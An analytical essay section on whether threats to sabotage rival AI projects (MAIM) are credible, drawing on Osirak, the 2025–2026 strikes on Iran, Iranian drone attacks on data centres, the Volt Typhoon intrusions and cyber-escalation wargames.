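The danger from Osirak depended on how much plutonium it could produce, and estimates varied widely. Iraqi scientists expected about 2 kilograms a year and the French about 4. Israel, which attacked the reactor, had the highest estimate, at about 8 kilograms, while the CIA's 1983 estimate was about 1. Even the most compact bomb needs around 5 kilograms, so Iraq would have had enough for its first bomb in about eight months on the Israeli estimate and in five years on the CIA's.

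Reiter argued in 2005 that Iraq would not have got a bomb from Osirak. French technicians worked at the site every day, and international inspectors were to visit once or twice a month. To divert enough plutonium for one weapon, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. France supplied the fuel and could have cut it off if anyone noticed the diversion.

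After the raid, Saddam released his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israeli aggression. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq also hid the programme, and Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their facilities. Meanwhile, Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins.

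Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett, whose argument Reiter disputes, argued that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved too difficult. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, argues that the raids on Iraq and Syria caused much longer delays than technical trouble alone would have. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, thought that even a modest delay was enough, because the Gulf War came before Iraq could finish a bomb. Reiter replies that Iraq would have failed to build one by 1991 even without the raid, because its engineers had not solved other problems of bomb design.

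Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on newer Iraqi sources, finds that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. By its account, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability within ten years. Reiter thinks a weapons effort was already under way in 1981, so he and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about how much the raid caused. They agree that it made Saddam more determined and his programme harder to see.

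That finding is a problem for a policy of deterrence by sabotage. Once Israel had shown that it would attack, Saddam had good reason to expect another attack, and he responded by hiding his programme. In the worked example, an attack that fails to remove the danger leaves the target's gain from success, G, unchanged, but in Iraq the attack seems to have raised it.

### Which programmes attract an attack

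In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) gathered every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons, and tested statistically what made this more likely. They found evidence that it was more likely when the two countries had a history of violent conflict, when the target's government was highly autocratic, and when the countries' foreign policy interests diverged. The estimated effect of violent conflict was nearly three times its margin of statistical error. Fox and colleagues later obtained the same estimate from Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test the choice of model.

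Fuhrmann and Kreps report that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states from attacking. Governments accepted substantial risks when they thought a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten them. If the same holds for superintelligence, a rival would be unwise to dismiss a threat of sabotage just because carrying it out could bring retaliation or condemnation.

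However, Fuhrmann's own survey of the cases suggests some caution. He writes that the United States spared China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences, and that India called off a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation. A factor can matter in several cases without having a clear average effect across a small sample. More importantly, the statistics cover only targets without nuclear weapons. The worst retaliation in the data is therefore far milder than what China or the United States could inflict, and the finding cannot show that governments would ignore retaliation on that scale.

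Most of the attacks also took place during wars. Allied commandos and bombers attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. According to the political science site Good Authority, the only two peacetime strikes between 1941 and 2025 were Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. A state at war already faces most of the harm that starting one would bring. This supports Delaney's point about AI infrastructure in a war over Taiwan.

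The pattern also fits an American attack on a Chinese programme better than a Chinese attack on an American one. The two countries fought each other in Korea and their interests diverge widely, but only China is an autocracy. In Fuhrmann's survey, every strike on a country without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy. He argues that other countries fear what autocrats would do with a bomb because autocrats seem less bound by law and domestic institutions. But Chinese leaders may find American institutions less reassuring than other democracies do.

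### Years of threats against Iran

Iran heard threats for well over a decade before the bombing began. President Obama said "all options are on the table". In 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told an American audience that nobody could safely wait much longer and that he would never let his people "live in the shadow of annihilation".

The Iranians had reason to doubt threats to attack their nuclear programme. Good Authority noted that two successive heads of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had suggested that a nuclear-armed Iran would not threaten Israel's existence. Iran had also made itself a harder target than Iraq. Fuhrmann listed six sites that an attacker would probably have to destroy to set the programme back significantly, compared with one in Iraq. Iran could also respond to an attack by closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's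 oil passes.

The main attack of those years was a secret one using the Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it. By MIRI's figure, the worm damaged only about one in ten of the centrifuges it could reach, and Iran continued to enrich uranium.

Stuxnet did not start a war, probably in part because it was secret. Iran could not prove who was responsible, and the worm had not killed anyone, so Iran's leaders could absorb the loss without appearing to submit to a foreign power. But because nobody claimed the attack, it came with no demand, and Iranian officials could have concluded that the Americans and Israelis chose covert sabotage because they were afraid of an open fight. About fifteen years passed between Stuxnet and the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, and a government that escalates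 that slowly gives its target little reason to expect the next step.

### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day and continued until 24 June, and the United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June. These dates appear in the IAEA's November 2026 report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *Text of Rafael Grossi's report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026).

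Estimates of the damage conflicted immediately. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment sites. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, estimated in a leaked early assessment that they had set the programme back by months. A Pentagon spokesman later said one to two years.

Inspectors might have settled the question, but the IAEA withdrew them at the end of June for their safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement that September on how inspections could resume lasted until 20 November, when Iran declared it void. Before the strikes Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far short of the 90 per cent needed for a bomb. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the fate of that stockpile was still uncertain in November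 2026. The IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted it, though this is not evidence that it did.

The bombing also prevented the first inspection of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there on the 13th, the day Israel attacked. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was.

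The strikes on Iran appear to have caused more than a brief interruption. In October 2026, sixteen months after the strikes, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi rules out confirming that Iran's nuclear programme is peaceful* (2026). But Grossi could speak only about known sites, and after the 1981 attack on Iraq's reactor, the Iraqi work that mattered went on elsewhere.

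On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States began a second, much larger war against Iran and again hit nuclear sites. The opening attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) describes American aircraft still bombing an Iranian missile site in mid-November, and Bahrain and Kuwait still shooting at incoming drones. Israel suffered almost no consequences for bombing Osirak, but a state that expected the same after attacking Iran would have been badly wrong.

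### Why the threats did not stop Iran

Iran seems to have taken the danger of attack seriously. It built an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, and Reiter names it among the states that dispersed and concealed their facilities after the attack on Osirak. But a government can take a threat seriously enough to protect its programme without being willing to stop it. In the worked example, the United States halted only if it thought a missile strike was at least about 70 per cent likely, and a target that can protect its sites will halt only if it thinks a strike is even more likely than that.

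The record of the threats gave Iran some reason to think an attack less likely, because its programme had advanced year after year without being bombed. But that record was a poor guide to Israel's conduct in 2025, because circumstances had changed. Good Authority had suggested that Israel was less alarmed by Iran because the two had never fought a direct war, but in 2024 they twice exchanged missile and air strikes. Fuhrmann and Kreps found this kind of violent history very important. The case also fits Press's argument against judging states by their past conduct.

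Iran also moved towards the bomb gradually. Under a 2015 agreement it had limited uranium enrichment to 3.67 per cent. It later enriched to 60 per cent, and no one has shown that it went further. Deterrence may have partly worked, because Iran stopped short of the step it thought most likely to bring an attack. If so, Iran misjudged which step that was. MIRI has a similar worry about gradual progress in AI research, where both sides can misjudge how much progress is too much.

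The threats against Iran also came with only a weak assurance that it would be left alone if it complied. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, even though inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to it. After that, Iranian leaders had little reason to expect that giving up their programme would protect them. The problem has since worsened. JNS reports that Iran told the IAEA that inspections could not resume until the American military threat was lifted, and Washington is unlikely to lift the threat while it cannot see what Iran is doing.

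In Iran, carrying out the threat of sabotage ended most of the existing inspections, which counts against the hope of Hendrycks and colleagues that such a threat could win inspections. The attackers may have set the programme back, but they would now have to decide on any further strike knowing less about the programme than they did before the first.

### Drones against data centres

During the 2026 war, Iran also attacked data centres, the kind of building that a threat of AI sabotage would put at risk. On 1 March Iranian drones directly hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and another landed close enough to damage a third in Bahrain. According to AWS statements quoted in *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026), the strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and the water used to fight fires caused further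 damage. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, in calling this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres far enough apart that one can take over if another fails. The drones disabled two of the UAE's three zones, and customers lost banking, payment and food delivery services. The disruption looked limited until April, when a second zone in Bahrain failed and the whole region went offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, as Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports. Most customers had moved their work to other regions by then.

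A few cheap weapons can therefore disable a large data centre for months, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that such buildings are vulnerable. The customers carried on elsewhere, which also supports MIRI's point that sabotage mostly causes delay. Developers who keep copies of their models in several places could do the same if they could find enough spare chips, which are much scarcer than ordinary cloud capacity.

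In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI among the partners, as a possible target. The video included a map captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The threat was highly credible because Iran had hit similar buildings the month before, yet the first phase of construction is expected to continue. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources, the Emirati government will probably spread the larger campus across the country instead of building it on one site, and is considering air defences and putting some facilities underground. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is going ahead as planned.

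So a credible threat to an AI project led its owners to protect it, much as the attack on Osirak led Saddam to disperse his laboratories. The parallel is limited because Iran wanted to punish countries that host American forces and did not demand that anyone stop developing AI, so cancelling the project would not have made the UAE safe. The largest data centres may also still be too big and too hot to bury easily, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* reports that officials are thinking of placing the facilities that hold the most sensitive data underground or inside mountains, which is a more modest aim than hiding five gigawatts of computing.

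### How far the comparison with AI holds

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja likened MAIM to the "ongoing US preemption" of Iran's nuclear efforts, and the comparison is right in an important respect. Israel and the United States attacked because they thought the programme was dangerous, and they were willing to do so for a delay of uncertain length. Their attacks are evidence against some critics' claim that no government would start a fight for a few months or years of delay.

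But the targets were much weaker than a superpower. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons, and each time the attackers could fly over the country and bomb it with acceptable losses. Suppose, using the formula from the worked example and again with invented numbers, that an air raid has a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of starting a war, and that the attacker's loss would be 30 from the war and 100 from being dominated. The attacker then does better to strike whenever it puts the chance of domination above about 3 per cent. If the loss from war is instead 150, because the target has nuclear weapons, the threshold rises to about 16 per cent. With the lower chance of success and higher risk of war that the example gave for a missile strike on the United States, the threshold was 57 per cent.

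A government with moderate fears can still bomb a country without nuclear weapons, such as Iraq, but it would have to be close to convinced that disaster was coming to bomb a nuclear power. The Israeli and American attacks therefore show that such governments are willing to attack when the consequences are bearable. A Chinese or American leader could accept this and still expect a nuclear-armed rival to hold back.

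Few cases come closer to the situation MAIM describes. The Soviet Union seriously considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, five years after the first Chinese test, but did not. Iraq fired missiles towards the nuclear site of a nuclear-armed state in 1991, but it was already under heavy bombardment and had little left to protect.

The attackers were also in a different position. Israel and the United States were stopping a weaker country from catching up, whereas in the scenario Delaney analyses, China is behind and sabotages the leader. Iran's drone strikes are the nearest example of a weaker state attacking a stronger one's computing infrastructure. But Iran launched them only after the stronger state had killed its supreme leader, and it targeted buildings in countries that could not retaliate as the United States could.

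Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM only to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. By that modest standard, the campaign against Iran had partly succeeded by November 2026. The known enrichment sites were apparently idle, but verification was further off than before the bombing. Israel and the United States could tolerate that for a while because they could bomb Iran again, as they had already done once. A state that had attacked a nuclear-armed rival's data centres could not count on being able to attack again.

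## Volt Typhoon and threats that depend on secret means

A threat to bomb a nuclear-armed rival is hard to believe, so a threat against an American or Chinese AI programme would rest mainly on the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder, covert sabotage and open cyberattack. But cyber operations are awkward to threaten because they depend on flaws that the target does not know about. The attacker has to reveal something about the capability for the target to fear it, and revealing enough to be convincing allows the target to look for the flaw and fix it.

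### Why a detailed cyber threat defeats itself

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, trace the problem to a difference between cyber operations and nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders paraded missiles through Red Square in front of foreign attachés and let American satellites photograph their missile and submarine bases. This openness did little to weaken their threat, because no defence could reliably stop every missile, however much the Americans knew. Stuxnet, by contrast, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. An unknown software flaw can sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars but is worth almost nothing once it is public.

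A state that threatens a cyberattack in enough detail to convince the target also tells the target enough to repair its defences. A vaguer threat sounds like a bluff. The target could promise not to use what it learned, but nobody would believe it. Gartzke and Lindsay compare this to Pearl Harbor, where Japan could not reveal beforehand what it could do because the United States would have dispersed its fleet. They conclude that cyber operations "are best used rather than threatened".

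A warning can weaken the threat it is meant to support. In the worked example, China's cyberattack has a 40 per cent chance of success and stops being worthwhile below about 22 per cent. Suppose China proves its ability by describing one of its ways in, and American engineers close it, cutting the chance of success to 20 per cent. China's expected loss from attacking rises from 42 to 51, while its expected loss from waiting is 50, so it would no longer carry out its threat.

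Keeping the means of sabotage secret is also dangerous. Gartzke and Lindsay worry most about hacking of nuclear command systems, because a government might keep relying on a deterrent that its opponent had secretly disabled. Similarly, a government that does not know a rival has penetrated its data centres will race with more confidence than it should. The roundtable *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* describes contradictory views of how such uncertainty affects a crisis, with some scholars expecting it to push states towards striking first.

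### When a state can afford to reveal

States sometimes reveal secret capabilities, and *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) tries to explain when. A state can conceal a capability, assert that it exists, or demonstrate it. Opponents tend to disbelieve assertions. A demonstration convinces them but also helps them find a countermeasure. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring revealed it, the Soviets developed countermeasures, and the United States needed years to regain some of its lost tracking ability.

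Green and Long suggest asking how easily the state could replace the capability and how easily the opponent could counter it. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a way of interfering with Soviet command systems. It had no good substitute and the Soviets could probably have fixed the weakness easily, so Washington had good reason to hide it. But after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying. The United States could get similar intelligence from other sources, and the Soviet air defence bureaucracy was likely to resist changing its procedures. In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long also find signalling more likely when a capability can be duplicated and the opponent's ability to respond is in doubt.

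The first of these conditions matters a great deal in the worked example. Suppose China has three independent ways into the American project, each with a 40 per cent chance of working. Its chance of success is about 78 per cent if it uses all three, and 64 per cent if it reveals one and uses the other two. Revealing one also gives the Americans evidence of what Chinese hackers can do. This assumes that engineers who close one hole do not find the others, though a frightened company might well find them.

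A state can also try to show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States seems to have managed this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, by letting the Soviets learn that the technology was real while feeding them false details. In 1988 the CIA still saw no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it. This is harder with sabotage, because a cyberattack leaves traces on the victim's own machines, whereas a bomber stays in American hands. Gartzke and Lindsay allow for attacks that the target could not undo quickly even after learning of them, such as devices planted in hard-to-reach hardware. A saboteur with that kind of access to a rival's data centres could reveal it and still have a usable threat until the repairs were finished.

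### What the Americans found

Volt Typhoon is the best-documented recent case of a hidden capability coming to light, though it did not involve AI. Hackers known by that name to security researchers hid in the networks of organisations that run essential American services. The main public account is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, which the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued in February 2024 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and other partners. The agencies said that the hackers worked for the Chinese state and confirmed break-ins at multiple organisations, mostly in communications, energy, transport and water, on the American mainland and in territories including Guam. In some cases the hackers had kept their access for at least five years.

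The agencies concluded from the hackers' behaviour that the group was preparing for a crisis. Unlike spies, who collect information, the hackers did very little once inside. They studied the networks, returned over the years to renew their stolen passwords, and worked towards the computers that control physical equipment. In one confirmed case they had reached a control system and could have reached another. The agencies judged with high confidence that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt essential services. In an announcement carried by TSA (2024), the US transport security agency, officials described a shift in Chinese activity from espionage to preparing disruptive attacks.

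The choice of targets supports that reading, since a water company holds little information worth five years of spying. But it does not establish what Chinese leaders would order. CISA also quotes the American intelligence community's 2024 assessment that a Chinese strike on infrastructure would aim to deter military action by hindering decisions, spreading panic and slowing the movement of troops. China would then be deterring by carrying out the attack, as Gartzke and Lindsay would expect. A government that wanted to send a warning in peacetime would hardly have kept its intruders hidden for five years. Any warning probably came only after the Americans had found them.

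### The meeting in Geneva

Beijing had denied any part in the intrusions. American officials were used to hearing Chinese counterparts blame a criminal group or accuse the United States of an overactive imagination, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. Chinese officials met a delegation from the outgoing Biden administration in Geneva in December 2024. The Wall Street Journal reported the following April that Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at China's foreign ministry, had indicated at the meeting that the intrusions resulted from American military support for Taiwan. Most of the American delegation took this as a tacit admission and a warning to stay out of a war over the island.

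*China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (Paganini, 2025) and *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* (SecurityWeek) have headlines that go further than the evidence. The newspaper's sources were American officials, most of them unnamed. They said that neither Wang nor his colleagues had directly said China was responsible, and the newspaper called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". Experienced diplomats may have understood the remarks correctly, but the public has only one side's account of the conversation.

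### Whether discovery made the threat more credible

The discovery of Volt Typhoon gave the United States much better evidence of Chinese capability. Before 2023, a Chinese claim to have hackers inside American utilities would have sounded like boasting, but American agencies then made the claim themselves, with details. Gartzke and Lindsay note that a reputation for skill can discourage opponents or make them somewhat paranoid. They think Stuxnet's exposure helped the United States in this way, even though many American officials deplored the exposure.

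But China also lost some of its means when the intrusions were discovered. CISA and its partners told companies what to look for and how to remove the intruders. The Record reports that in early 2024 the Justice Department confirmed it had disrupted a network of hijacked devices the group was using. Nobody outside the two governments can say how much access China kept. But by Green and Long's two tests, it probably lost less than a typical attacker would. It had broken into many organisations, so it could replace one foothold with another. CISA also describes some of the victims as small, with limited cybersecurity, so they were likely to respond slowly.

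The Geneva remarks bear on whether China is willing to use its capability. The Americans had already published much of what they knew, so China could hint at responsibility without revealing anything technical. The hint also attached a condition to the capability for the first time. Slashdot's *WSJ Says China 'Acknowledged Its Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks'* quotes the newspaper's report, in which Dakota Cary of the security firm SentinelOne argued that a Chinese official would acknowledge this only on instructions from the top. He took it to mean that China wanted Washington to know it had the capability and was willing to use it.

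That is a reasonable inference about the message, but the message is weak evidence of resolve, because a Chinese leadership that would never risk blacking out an American city could have sent Wang to Geneva with the same instructions. To the extent that the threat is believable, it is because China has long treated Taiwan as a vital interest and a war there would already have begun by the time China acted. Press's theory of credibility would lead to the same conclusion.

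The accounts of the meeting do not report any change in American policy on Taiwan. The State Department said it would act against Chinese hacking, and senior officials promised more offensive cyber operations. *Trump calls for more aggressive responses to cyberattacks in long-awaited cyber strategy* (2026) describes a White House plan from that March to use offensive operations to "raise the costs" for adversaries, although the plan names neither China nor Russia. A credible threat can still lead its target to build up its defences and make threats of its own.

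### The American nuclear warning

The United States has a different way to deter cyberattacks on its infrastructure, which relies on nuclear weapons that rivals already know it has. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a formal statement of nuclear policy, the first Trump administration wrote that it would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* identifies that clause as a departure from the Obama administration's 2010 review. The phrase could cover a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, although it does not mention cyberattacks.

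The policy has outlasted two changes of president. The Biden administration hoped to move towards saying that nuclear weapons exist solely to deter nuclear attack, but in 2022 it still reserved them for "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks" (quoted in TheBlaze, *Pentagon changes postwar policy to allow nuclear strikes against non-nuclear threats*). In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told senators that he planned no new posture review because the 2018 policy was "very good" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*, 2026). That August, Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the commander of American nuclear forces, confirmed that the policy on when to use nuclear weapons would stay the same.

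Both men were then previewing a separate review of nuclear strategy, and Colby's case for it shows how doubtful the threat is. He said that existing strategic options could bring a catastrophe out of proportion to the dispute or, "more plausibly", lead political leaders to refuse to use them (Liang, 2026, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*). He wants smaller nuclear options that a president might actually order. According to Breaking Defense (2026), Correll told reporters that he thought about escalation much more broadly than in nuclear terms, and he mentioned non-kinetic capabilities, which include cyber operations. If the Pentagon's head of policy expects a president to balk at the largest options in a war between great powers, a Chinese planner can expect the same after a cyberattack.

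### Why nobody has blacked out the American grid

Gartzke and Lindsay partly agree with Hendrycks and Khoja that vague American warnings have protected the power grid. They think threats of military retaliation are not credible against small, daily intrusions, but may limit how much damage an attacker is willing to do.

The record also fits other explanations. The 2018 wording cannot be the whole explanation, because in 2016 Gartzke and Lindsay were already writing about the historical absence of cyber catastrophes. American policy then neither explicitly threatened a nuclear response nor ruled one out. An attacker might also fear American air strikes, sanctions or hacking, any of which a president would use more readily than a nuclear weapon.

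Sceptics of cyberwar offer the simpler explanation that the few states able to cause a large blackout have little to gain from one. Gartzke and Lindsay generally find this persuasive. A peacetime attack would anger the United States and reveal the method without gaining the attacker anything. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid is consistent with both explanations, because Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack and was already in conflict with Russia, which gave the attacker a motive that no state currently has against the United States.

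Volt Typhoon helps to rule out the explanation that foreign hackers cannot get in. SecurityWeek reports that the group spent 300 days inside the US electric grid in 2023. The hackers may have held back from sabotage because China feared retaliation, because they were saving their access for a war, or both. Only a serious crisis would show how much each reason mattered. American warnings did not stop China from preparing, which suggests that such warnings would not keep its hackers out of American data centres either. At most, they might discourage China from using the access.

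Even if the nuclear warning does protect the grid, it would only weakly support a threat of AI sabotage. Gartzke and Lindsay write that "Ambiguity does not deter", while Hendrycks and Khoja call ambiguity an asset, but the two pairs are referring to different kinds of ambiguity. In the American warning, the weapons are visible and only the threshold is unclear. In a threat of cyber sabotage, the target cannot see the weapon either, so it has to guess both whether the threatening state would act and whether it could.

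The warning is also less of an obstacle to quiet sabotage of an AI project than Wildeford and Delaney suggest. A blackout that killed people might count as a strategic attack, but a corrupted training run harms nobody directly, and a president would find it very hard to justify a nuclear response. The risk of such a response would grow if the sabotage spread to power supplies outside the data centre, or if the US government regarded the project as essential to national survival.

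### Sabotage disguised as an ordinary failure

Large training runs go wrong for innocent reasons, such as faulty chips or mistakes in the code. Sabotage that looked like one of these failures would carry little risk of escalation, and the saboteur could reuse the method, but the attack would send the target no message.

Claiming responsibility for sabotage would invite retaliation and prompt the rival to search for the method. China had little to lose in Geneva by hinting at its role in the intrusions, because the Americans had already found the intruders. If the rival still regarded a failure as an accident, a government that claimed responsibility would be giving up a method that still worked in order to make its threat credible.

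The conditions that helped China in the Volt Typhoon case are also less favourable here. A state threatening American infrastructure can target many weakly defended organisations. Advanced AI projects are few, and the companies that run them employ many of the world's best programmers, who could respond quickly once they discovered an intruder. The lax security that Hendrycks and Khoja describe makes a first act of sabotage easier, but it also leaves the companies much to improve after discovering it. A saboteur who expects only one good opportunity will want to save it for the moment of greatest danger rather than use it to send a signal.

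Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that fear of sabotage can deter without any signal, even if nobody learns who was responsible. Gartzke and Lindsay's remark about paranoia supports this. They distinguish general deterrence, which discourages serious challenges over the long run, from immediate deterrence in a particular crisis, and expect a reputation for cyber skill to help mainly with the first. Such fear does not depend on a disclosed method, so the target has nothing specific to fix. It could also outlast any single repair, since engineers who remove one intruder cannot prove that there are no others.

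The fear would have to be very strong to stop a determined state. In the worked example, the United States would halt only if it put the chance of hidden sabotage ruining the project above 80 per cent. That threshold would fall to 50 per cent if guarding and checking everything raised the remaining cost of the project from 20 to 50. A government that had just found foreign code in its training systems could conceivably be that afraid. A milder fear would more likely lead it to spend money on security, or to test its models for longer before relying on them. Longer testing would slow the race a little, which Hendrycks and Khoja would count as a gain.

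When a state fears sabotage that its rival has never openly threatened, it also has no stated red line to stay behind and no assurance that its projects will be left alone if it does. If it believes the rival's hackers will sabotage any advanced project they can reach, avoiding an intelligence recursion makes it no safer, so it has no particular reason to avoid one. It might also blame the rival for a training run that failed because of bad chips, and retaliate for an attack that never happened.

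## What people do in wargames and survey experiments

Governments rarely face a decision like this one, so researchers have put people into invented crises to see what they would do. In a survey experiment, different people read different versions of a story, and the researchers compare their answers. In a wargame, players act as governments and choose a response. The results roughly fit the worked example, in which China would launch a cyberattack but not a missile strike. Players steal secrets and hack with little hesitation, and they seldom use nuclear weapons. Their choices between those extremes are harder to predict, and many accept conventional fighting once a neighbour has invaded or a rival is about to win a race. Researchers have much less evidence that the threat of sabotage makes a target stop.

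### Whether Americans would want to hit back

A government considering sabotage has to guess how angrily the target will respond. In a study published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether Americans judge an attack by the harm it does or by the weapon used. Schneider's slides, posted online by the research company NSI (2018), describe what appears to be the same experiment. It had nine versions of an attack on an American power plant, which varied the means (hackers, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon) and the harm (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout). The researchers measured support for retaliatory air strikes.

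According to an article on the survey in Good Authority, respondents were much less willing to use force after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack with a similar death toll. Only 42 per cent were willing to respond with force when a cyberattack had killed thousands of Americans. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later paper on covert attacks, notes that the reason is unclear, since people have similar psychological reactions to cyber and conventional terrorism.

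This finding makes cyber sabotage look safer for the state that carries it out, which makes a threat of it easier to believe. It also makes it more doubtful that a president would order massive retaliation for a ruined training run, since the public would probably not support it. But a president can retaliate without majority support, and the survey is not evidence of how Chinese citizens or leaders would react to American sabotage.

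The respondents were ordinary Americans, but people with more expertise seem to make a similar distinction. Schneider, who now directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told The Record that wargame players respond completely differently to cyberattacks than to physical attacks.

*Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment, a survey that varies several features of an attack at once. American respondents supported retaliation in kind, and became more willing to escalate as the harm increased. If that is right, a state that hacked an American AI project should expect hackers to attack its own AI projects, which would do it little harm if those projects were far behind.

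The public's tolerance of cyberattacks is less helpful to a state that wants to show resolve. Hendrycks and Khoja expect early acts of sabotage to convince the target that worse will follow. But in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) conclude from simulations and surveys that cyber operations do not push decision-makers towards military force. They see such operations as an "offramp", a way to respond to a crisis without fighting. If leaders use cyberattacks to avoid fighting, a target can reasonably treat one as a substitute for a missile strike rather than a prelude to it.

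### A secret way into a rival's nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a much larger wargame that tested how people use a hidden cyber capability against a nuclear power. The game concerned nuclear command systems rather than AI. It involved 580 people in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford University and a nuclear weapons laboratory. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed country in dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region.

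In the milder of two crises, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in the region and declared the region its own. In the severe crisis, it invaded and readied its nuclear forces. The researchers varied what the teams knew about hacking. Some teams had secret access to the neighbour's command system that would probably stop it from launching nuclear weapons. Others learned that the neighbour had such access to their own system. The remaining teams were in both situations or neither. Nobody knew how long the access or its effects would last.

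| What the team had | Nuclear alert, milder crisis | Used its access, milder crisis | Used its access, severe crisis | Used nuclear weapons, severe crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the neighbour's system | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Access, and a weakness of its own | 38% | About half as often | 92% | 11% |
| A weakness only | 28% | – | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | – | 0% |

Most teams with access used it once the crisis became severe. Their most common reason was to limit the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons, and many thought hacking was less likely to escalate the crisis than other options because it was covert. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without access still included such an attack in their plans for the severe crisis. A target would therefore be unwise to assume that a rival with access to its data centres would not use it. But the players were responding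 to an invasion, and fewer than half of even the teams with access and no weakness used their access in the milder crisis.

The results also bear on whether the target can deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate in kind. In the milder crisis, teams that knew they had a weakness themselves used their access about half as often as teams without one. In the severe crisis, the weakness no longer deterred them. Some said it made them more eager to act, because they wanted to disable the neighbour's weapons before the neighbour disabled theirs. Two states with vulnerable AI projects might similarly deter each other as long as neither believed its survival was at stake.

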